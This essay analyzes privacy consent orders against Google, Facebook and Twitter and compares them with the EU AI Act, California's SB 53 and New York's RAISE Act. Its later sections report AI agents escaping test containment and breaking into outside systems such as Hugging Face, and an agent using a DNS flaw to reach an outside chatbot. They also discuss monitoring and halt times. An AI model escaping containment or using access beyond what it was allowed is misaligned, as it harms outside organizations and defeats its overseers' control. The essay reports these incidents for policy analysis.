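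The FTC does not appear to have accused Google of breaking the order again. That is weak evidence of compliance, because in 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that it had misled users about location tracking, conduct close to what the order prohibits.

### Facebook's two orders

In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had repeatedly shared information after telling users they could keep it private. On the same day, it announced two chief privacy officers, one for policy and one for products. The FTC's order, which became final in 2012, required a privacy program and assessments much like those required of Google.

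Facebook's consent order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the developer of a personality quiz passed on data about up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the quiz. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. Newspapers revealed the scale of the problem in March 2018.

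In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC described as almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere, and accepted a second order. According to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*, Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the company was following its privacy program, and they risked personal civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Only a new privacy committee of the board could remove the compliance officers. The privacy program's assessor had to report to that committee every quarter, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor (FTC, 2019).

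Meta, formerly Facebook, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019 and that over 3,000 employees worked mainly on privacy. These self-reported figures measure effort, not results, and the GDPR and other laws would also have required some of the spending. Still, this is a much larger internal change than the first order produced. It may not last in its present form, since NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new products and features.

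The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the program (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). Campaigners highlighted its view that fixing them would take "substantial additional work" (EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*). In May 2023 the FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from under-18s' data. Meta would also have to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed that the program had no material gaps. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

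American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* criticized the FTC for relying on a 2021 report, the first in a series due every two years. The criticism is fair because a new program will have gaps and a good assessor should find them. The program's newness is less of an excuse for the FTC, which took about two years to act on the findings.

A long consent order can constrain the regulator as well as the company. Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite their settlement on its own. Meta had waived its right to challenge the second order when it settled, according to Hall Approved's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. FTC*, but the dispute was over whether the FTC could change that order again. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* concluded in January 2025 that it could. That May, an appeals court let Meta's challenge proceed, according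 to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In June, the two sides were still arguing over whether to pause the case, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, and Meta remained free of the new restrictions.

### Twitter before and after Elon Musk

Twitter's 2011 order followed two break-ins in 2009, in which intruders gained administrative control of the service and could send messages from other people's accounts. The order required a security program and banned false statements about privacy and security.

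The government alleged that from May 2013 to September 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, without telling them it would also use them to help advertisers target ads (The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations*). More than 140 million people provided this information, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022). Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, slightly over a dollar per person, and the FTC banned it from profiting from the data.

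Twitter's assessors may have had little reason to notice what the advertising department did with phone numbers, because their job was to examine the security program. But Twitter's security was poor too. In July 2020 hackers tricked employees, got into internal tools and took over accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. Much the same weakness had led to the order. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, alleged in 2022 that the company had never complied with the order, which Twitter disputed.

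Twitter's 2022 settlement added "robust compliance measures", including a privacy program, according to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*. Elon Musk bought Twitter five months later. Within two weeks, the chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had resigned.

The order still bound the company, and some of the remaining employees acted to comply with it. In December 2022, Musk told staff to give outside journalists wide access to internal systems, but longtime security employees arranged more limited access instead. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that following Musk's instruction would probably have violated the order. This may be the clearest example of an order affecting a decision inside any of the three companies, and it depended on a few people willing to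 resist a new owner during mass layoffs.

In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or loosen the order. It cited testimony from a partner at Ernst & Young, its former assessor, who felt that FTC staff had tried to influence the assessment before it began. The court refused in November. The FTC does not appear to have sought a penalty from X under the 2022 order.

### What does an assessor check?

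Under a typical order, the assessor describes the company's safeguards, explains why they suit its size and the sensitivity of its data and how they meet the order's requirements, and certifies that they are effective. The company usually chooses and pays the assessor. It also writes the policies and supplies most of the records that the assessor examines.

Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, criticized this arrangement in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She found that assessors often relied on statements by the company's own managers, and argued that people mistook the reports for audits. Chris Hoofnagle had raised similar concerns two years earlier in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*. PwC's first report on Google, for instance, covered the months in which Mayer exposed the Safari cookies, yet it found Google's privacy controls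 effective.

An audit that tests the system directly would look for different evidence. Consider how each method might check whether a company uses security phone numbers for advertising:

| | Assessment of the program | Direct test of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Policies, interviews and records from the company | Accounts the auditor controls, code and live data |
| Phone number check | Confirm that a policy limits the use of these numbers and that staff know about it | Give a new number for log-in security, then try to aim an advertisement at it |
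| Main weakness | The product may not follow the policy | The auditor finds only problems that someone thought to test for |

In 2018, a few researchers from Northeastern and Princeton universities ran roughly this test on Facebook without access to its systems. They found that advertisers could target users through phone numbers provided only for two-factor authentication, an extra security check at log-in. Years of assessments had not stopped the practice, which the FTC included in its 2019 complaint.

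Direct testing can't replace assessment entirely, because a product test won't show whether anyone is responsible for deleting old data. The 2019 Facebook order combines the two by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, rather than rely mainly on managers' assertions. Protiviti found gaps under these rules, whereas PwC had approved Facebook's controls under the old ones. The comparison is rough because the programs also differed, but it suggests that the assessor's instructions affect the findings.

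Pollution control offers better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. A privacy assessor who wants a company's business again has the same conflict of interest, although privacy is harder to measure than pollution.

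### Do other companies follow FTC settlements?

Orders may also influence companies they don't bind. Solove and Hartzog argue that FTC settlements work like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case. The FTC doesn't have to follow its earlier settlements, but Solove and Hartzog found that it rarely contradicted them and that its standards became more specific over time.

Privacy lawyers and former FTC officials also described how they used the settlements. Chris Wolf, who directed a law firm's privacy practice, read every order as soon as the FTC issued it and often cited past cases when advising clients. Toby Levin, a senior FTC attorney until 2005, said the agency meant each order to influence every company with a similar practice. If other companies ignored it, the FTC might send them warning letters or bring more cases.

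This is good evidence that lawyers read the orders, but it doesn't show what their clients did next. The people Solove and Hartzog consulted also had professional reasons to think that FTC orders matter. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that companies may settle claims they could have defeated in court, and that a compromise that works for one company may not suit others. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* argues that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting rules probably differ too.

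A federal appeals court partly agreed with the skeptics in 2015. It upheld the FTC's power to sue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, but accepted that earlier consent orders had done little to help Wyndham work out what the law required. It thought the FTC's complaints were more helpful.

### Did uncertainty strengthen privacy officers?

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom other specialists had identified as leaders in the field (at nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*). They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and told Solove they had conducted over 100 interviews, including some with engineers and regulators.

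A 1994 study found that American executives largely ignored privacy and left it to middle managers. Bamberger and Mulligan later found that leading American companies had put senior officers with access to top management in charge of it. These officers said that specific privacy laws set only a minimum, and they attributed the change partly to the FTC, along with campaigners, the media and the growth of a privacy profession. The FTC enforces a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, with no complete checklist for companies to follow, so a company needs someone who can predict what the agency and the public will object to.

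Penguin's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024) found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous, while French and Spanish companies concentrated on compliance procedures. This seems to support the idea that ambiguous regulation strengthens privacy management, but the five countries compared also differ in many other ways. For example, German law had required many companies to appoint data protection officers since the 1970s, which could explain the officers' status even if ambiguity had no effect.

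The choice of interviewees is a bigger limitation. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) states that they did not intend the answers to generalize to companies broadly. Privacy officers also have an obvious interest in the conclusion that their role is important. And a company with a powerful privacy team can still suffer a disastrous breach. Bamberger and Mulligan praise Yahoo for giving its privacy staff more resources and for later resisting US surveillance demands, but in 2013 hackers stole data on all three billion Yahoo accounts.

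Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, is more critical of the same profession, arguing that policies, training and assessments can become symbols of compliance that replace real protection. The early assessments of Google and Facebook fit this argument, while the actions of the Twitter employees who limited journalists' access in 2022 fit Bamberger and Mulligan's account.

### Do repeat violations show that the orders failed?

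A company under a consent order may have more violations on record even if the order has improved its behavior, because regulators watch it more closely. Suppose a company without an order commits a serious violation in 30% of years, and the FTC detects and proves one in ten. The FTC then records a violation in 3% of years. If an order cuts the true rate to 15% but lets the FTC prove four in ten, the FTC records a violation in 6% of years, twice as often as before, although the company commits them half as often.

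These figures are invented, and the explanation fits the three cases imperfectly. A student exposed Google's violation, newspapers exposed Facebook's, and Twitter disclosed its own. All three companies were so prominent that outsiders would have watched them even without the orders. The orders made more difference after the violations came to light, because they let the FTC seek penalties that it could not have imposed for a first offense.

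The Facebook and Twitter violations also continued for years while assessors were filing reports. I think this is strong evidence that the early assessments were inadequate, but only weak evidence that the orders did nothing. Nobody outside Google or Facebook knows how many bad ideas their privacy reviewers stopped before launch. Most companies under FTC privacy orders also seem never to have faced a second case, although the FTC may not have looked.

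To settle the question, researchers would need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on how closely the FTC is watching. They could run the same automated tests on the apps and websites of companies under orders and those of similar companies that the FTC investigated but didn't place under an order. Ideally, they would start before the orders took effect.

Researchers can also test whether an order matters by looking at what a company does after it expires. The FTC's 2002 order against Microsoft, over its Passport log-in service, ended in 2022. Google's is due to end in August 2032 at the earliest, because the government's 2012 complaint over the Safari cookies restarted its 20-year term. If a company cuts its privacy staff or does worse on outside tests soon after its order ends, the order was probably making a difference. If nothing changes, the order may have had little effect, or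 it may have created habits that outlasted it.

The FTC could also run its own experiment by requiring direct testing in a randomly chosen half of its new orders. It could then compare how many problems the assessors found and how many the companies fixed between the two groups.

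## How do the new frontier AI laws combine guidance with penalties?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that impose duties such as written safety programs and incident reports on every large developer. A consent order imposes similar duties, but only on one company after a violation. The new laws leave much of the detail to the developers, or to a code that developers helped to shape, and set penalties for noncompliance.

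The EU's law faced its first test almost as soon as its penalties took effect, over the same break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents that the FTC is investigating.

### The EU's duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists developers' basic duties, which are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

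Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. The European Commission considers that the rules for general-purpose models apply to AI agents too.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trained on, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

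6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This model would just exceed the EU threshold. It would need about eight times as much computation to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

The Act does not specify which tests a developer has to run or how much risk is too much. The Commission provided more detail through a code of practice.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with nearly a thousand participants, including developers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply and show this in some other way. The Commission also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information.

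The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will identify risks and what level of risk it will accept. It sends this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.
2. For each model, it examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.
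3. It tests the model, often with outside evaluators, and compares the results with its own limits. It continues to develop or release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must cover any use of the model to develop other models, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out.
5. It reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

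The code therefore contains a rule for stopping, but the developer decides when its own limits require it to stop.

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta faced little immediate consequence for refusing, since the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year.

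Changes in developers' safety documents are hard to trace clearly to the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish such documents. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, two months after the final code listed the same risk. The code may have contributed, but Google presented the addition as a product of its own research.

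The code's main effect may be out of public view, because the AI Office now receives full frameworks and model reports that outsiders can't read. There seems to be no public case of a signatory delaying or redesigning a model because of these documents.

The AI Office is also still working out who should check the developers' tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on this question. The question deserves attention because PwC approved the privacy controls at Google and Facebook while both companies were violating their orders.

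### What can the Commission do to a developer?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the cap is €300 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission sends another before it can fine it, according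 to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

This resembles the GDPR's pyramid of powers, but the AI Act improves on it in two ways. First, only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't disrupt a case by opening an office in another member state, as happened with the Garante's case against OpenAI. Second, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer and make the developer's commitments legally binding. The AI Office could fine a developer for breaking one, much as the FTC can with a consent order. By contrast, the safeguards that Ireland's DPC negotiates are usually not binding.

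The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit in charge had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office and had set up a tool for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models and aimed to have the expanded capacity working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

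Until then the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. TikTok's mistaken assurances about where it stored European users' data suggest that they are right to worry.

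### The first test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests.

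Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect. According to Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the AI Act required OpenAI to report its incident. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has clarified that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This clarification should weaken the incentive to monitor less that Reed and colleagues described, but it doesn't remove it, because a report can still prompt an investigation.

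Bastians and Herbosch also warn that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An agent could break into a company's network without clearly causing any of these harms. The code fills some of this gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but only signatories have agreed to it.

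The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, Euractiv reported. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen first named the recipients of the safety requests in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and Inside IT added that several Chinese companies were too. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. Press accounts do not make clear whether the August requests already included the questions about the break-ins or whether those questions followed in October.

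According to Uuk, the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had an effect, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not opened proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

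There is no good evidence yet that the requests changed what either company does. Both companies briefed the Commission before it could compel them to, and the pauses in training that they later announced were voluntary. The prospect of a 3% fine may have encouraged some of this, but lawsuits, the FTC's investigation, or alarm at what had happened may have done so too.

### Does the Act cover a test inside a laboratory?

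The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute over this exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it was a stretch to count an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

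Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why somebody ought to be responsible, but it doesn't overcome the wording of the exemption. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and a laboratory that leaks a virus hasn't supplied it to anyone. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an escaped agent is in such conditions, but the phrase is meant to cover planned trials outside the laboratory. Scannell seems to have the better argument on this narrow point.

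The Commission has a stronger case if it focuses on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, the duty to assess and reduce its risks applied, whatever the status of the test. Pistillo notes that, for models the Act covers, the code requires developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

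The Commission may find it hardest to apply the Act to the unreleased model, an internal research model that had "the broadest confirmed role" in the break-in, according to OpenAI's own technical report. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this finding and argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Pistillo reaches a similar conclusion about models that a developer uses internally, unless it built and uses them solely for scientific research, but thinks that testing before such internal use is probably exempt.

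Guidance could matter here, as it did in the Court of Rome. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, which supports a broad reading of the duties. But the guidelines don't bind the EU courts, and a judge may not be persuaded by an interpretation that the Commission wrote itself and now relies on.

The exemption had a sensible purpose, since researchers could hardly work if every experiment needed a regulator's approval. Legislators wrote it when a failed test was unlikely to hurt anyone outside the building. If the courts side with Scannell, the EU will probably have to amend the Act to cover dangerous tests.

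### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
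| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the code | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
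| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Action by early December 2026 | Requests for information | No public penalty | None, as it was not yet in force |

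SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. This is close to the FTC's approach to deception, except that California can seek a penalty for the first broken promise.

SB 53 also deals more clearly than the AI Act with models that a company hasn't released. The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its models, as Pistillo notes. Large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

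In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written to comply with the law. The framework would probably not exist without SB 53, but the change is superficial because the document mostly describes practices that Anthropic already had.

A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because a vague commitment is harder to break. They can revise a framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. That pledge was part of a separate, voluntary safety policy. Anthropic mainly cited competition, and no evidence links the decision to SB 53.

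The first public accusation under SB 53 was about this sort of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model with high cyberattack capability without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

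The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Any shortcut worth more than the penalty would be profitable even if the state were certain to catch it, unless one decision counted as many violations. SB 53 therefore relies mainly on publicity, whistleblowers and the embarrassment of being caught.

California might not receive a report of an incident like OpenAI's, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's older computer crime law. The nonprofit could not have sued under SB 53, because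 only the attorney general can enforce that law's penalties.

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

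New York's law provides for a specialized office to oversee developers, publish reports and make rules. This makes it more like data protection supervision than California's law is, since California has no equivalent regulator. Neither law requires an independent assessor, although the FTC has included this requirement in its large privacy settlements for fifteen years.

### Have federal moves weakened the state laws?

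In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' rules remained in force. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appeared to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

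The FTC's proposed policy statement on state AI laws would probably have little effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, not to alter a model's answers.

Political pressure may have influenced state AI laws more than legal action has. Hochul signed the weaker RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, although negotiations over the changes had begun earlier and the industry had lobbied hard for them. The pressure may now ease. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes.

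### Who could stop a dangerous test?

Italy's Garante suspended ChatGPT ten days after the data leak in March 2023. The Commission had not opened proceedings more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission's powers took effect after the incidents and OpenAI had already ended the test. But the Commission also has weaker emergency powers.

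The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models contain no express interim power like the GDPR's temporary bans or the DPC's urgent court applications. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing, but it would normally gather evidence first. Other parts of the Act let authorities take provisional measures against AI systems on the European market, but those would not help much with a research model that nobody in Europe can buy.

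Even an immediate market ban would be poorly suited to these incidents. If the Commission had banned ChatGPT in Europe in July, OpenAI would have lost revenue and European users would have lost a service, but the company could have continued the same tests in the United States. An order to halt a particular kind of test until the developer fixed its containment would address the danger more directly.

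The EU would struggle to enforce such an order against computers in another country. California could enforce one more easily, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. But SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to stop a test or a release, and RAISE won't give New York that power either.

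## How far do the lessons of data protection carry over to advanced AI?

The EU, California and New York all lack the power to quickly halt a dangerous test inside an AI laboratory. If a legislature created that power, the best evidence about how developers would respond would come from data protection, where regulators mostly dealt with public products and with faults that companies could correct. The failures of summer 2026, by contrast, occurred in research systems that had no customers. Before anyone had fined them, OpenAI and Anthropic then made deeper changes than any privacy regulator had obtained from them.

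### Where the analogy breaks down

The Garante could put pressure on OpenAI in 2023 because Italians used ChatGPT. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no users, so a market ban would not have stopped the tests.

Unreleased models can also reach things that a customer's chatbot can't. OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A Japanese account of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that models that OpenAI's staff use before release can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

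Weak containment of an AI system is much harder for outsiders to spot than a missing privacy notice on a website. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent working on a training exercise that involved searching exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nobody outside the company would have noticed. Even OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, as the company acknowledged that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

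Privacy regulators faced a version of this problem with training data and with TikTok's servers. They most reliably obtained visible changes: notices, forms and age gates. Their record is therefore probably better than what the same tools would achieve for containment or testing.

Some harms from advanced AI would also be irreversible and enormous. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why the size of the harm matters for the choice of tool. Penalties after the event deter poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth €500 billion is considering a shortcut that would earn it €20 billion, with a 2% chance of causing €5 trillion of damage:

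- The developer can lose at most €500 billion, so its expected loss is 0.02 × €500 billion = €10 billion, and the shortcut pays.
- The expected damage to everyone is 0.02 × €5 trillion = €100 billion.

No fine can close that gap, even if the regulator is certain to impose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that liability alone won't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives aren't aligned. But part of Shavell's theory favors developers, because it holds that penalties work better than rules when a company understands the risk much better than the regulator does. AI developers usually have that advantage.

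The other obvious difference is how quickly AI developers release new models. Canada took three years to report on ChatGPT, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, it will go through six models during a three-year case. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for autonomous AI, partly because regulation assumes that the people in charge can foresee what their systems will do.

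Regulators' findings are less likely to become outdated if the case is about the developer's methods. A finding that a company contains its tests poorly still applies after the company retires the model involved, whereas a finding about GPT-4's training data largely lost its relevance when OpenAI retired GPT-4.

### What should make frontier developers easier to supervise?

There are very few frontier AI developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, which nobody could do for every organization under the GDPR. A regulator with 100 specialists could assign eight to each of those companies. Reed and colleagues also worry that knowledge of a system's risks is usually scattered among the companies that train, adapt and use it, although in an internal test one company does all three.

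The same few companies will also deal with the same regulators for years, and cooperation is easier to sustain when both sides expect to meet again. A company that thinks it will lose its regulator's trust for good if it cheats has reason to behave as long as

g ≤ v / r

where g is what it would gain by cheating once, v is what lighter supervision saves it each year, and r is its annual discount rate. If trust is worth €50 million a year and the company discounts at 10%, it should pass up any gain below €500 million. At 50% it will cheat for anything over €100 million. Long relationships therefore help least with the most impatient developers.

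Computing power gives regulators another advantage. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues point out that large AI data centers are easy to detect, that governments can count the chips and deny access to them, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Personal data has none of these properties, since anyone can easily copy it. But regulators can learn little about what a developer is doing by counting its chips. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, which usually needs far less computing power than training.

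### The pauses of 2026

| When | Company | What it paused | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold | The break-in, and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
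| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The agent that got online through the DNS flaw |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

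OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞. A person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In August the company had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they got a top-priority alert and could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. If the September alert fell under that rule, staff missed the target by roughly two hours.

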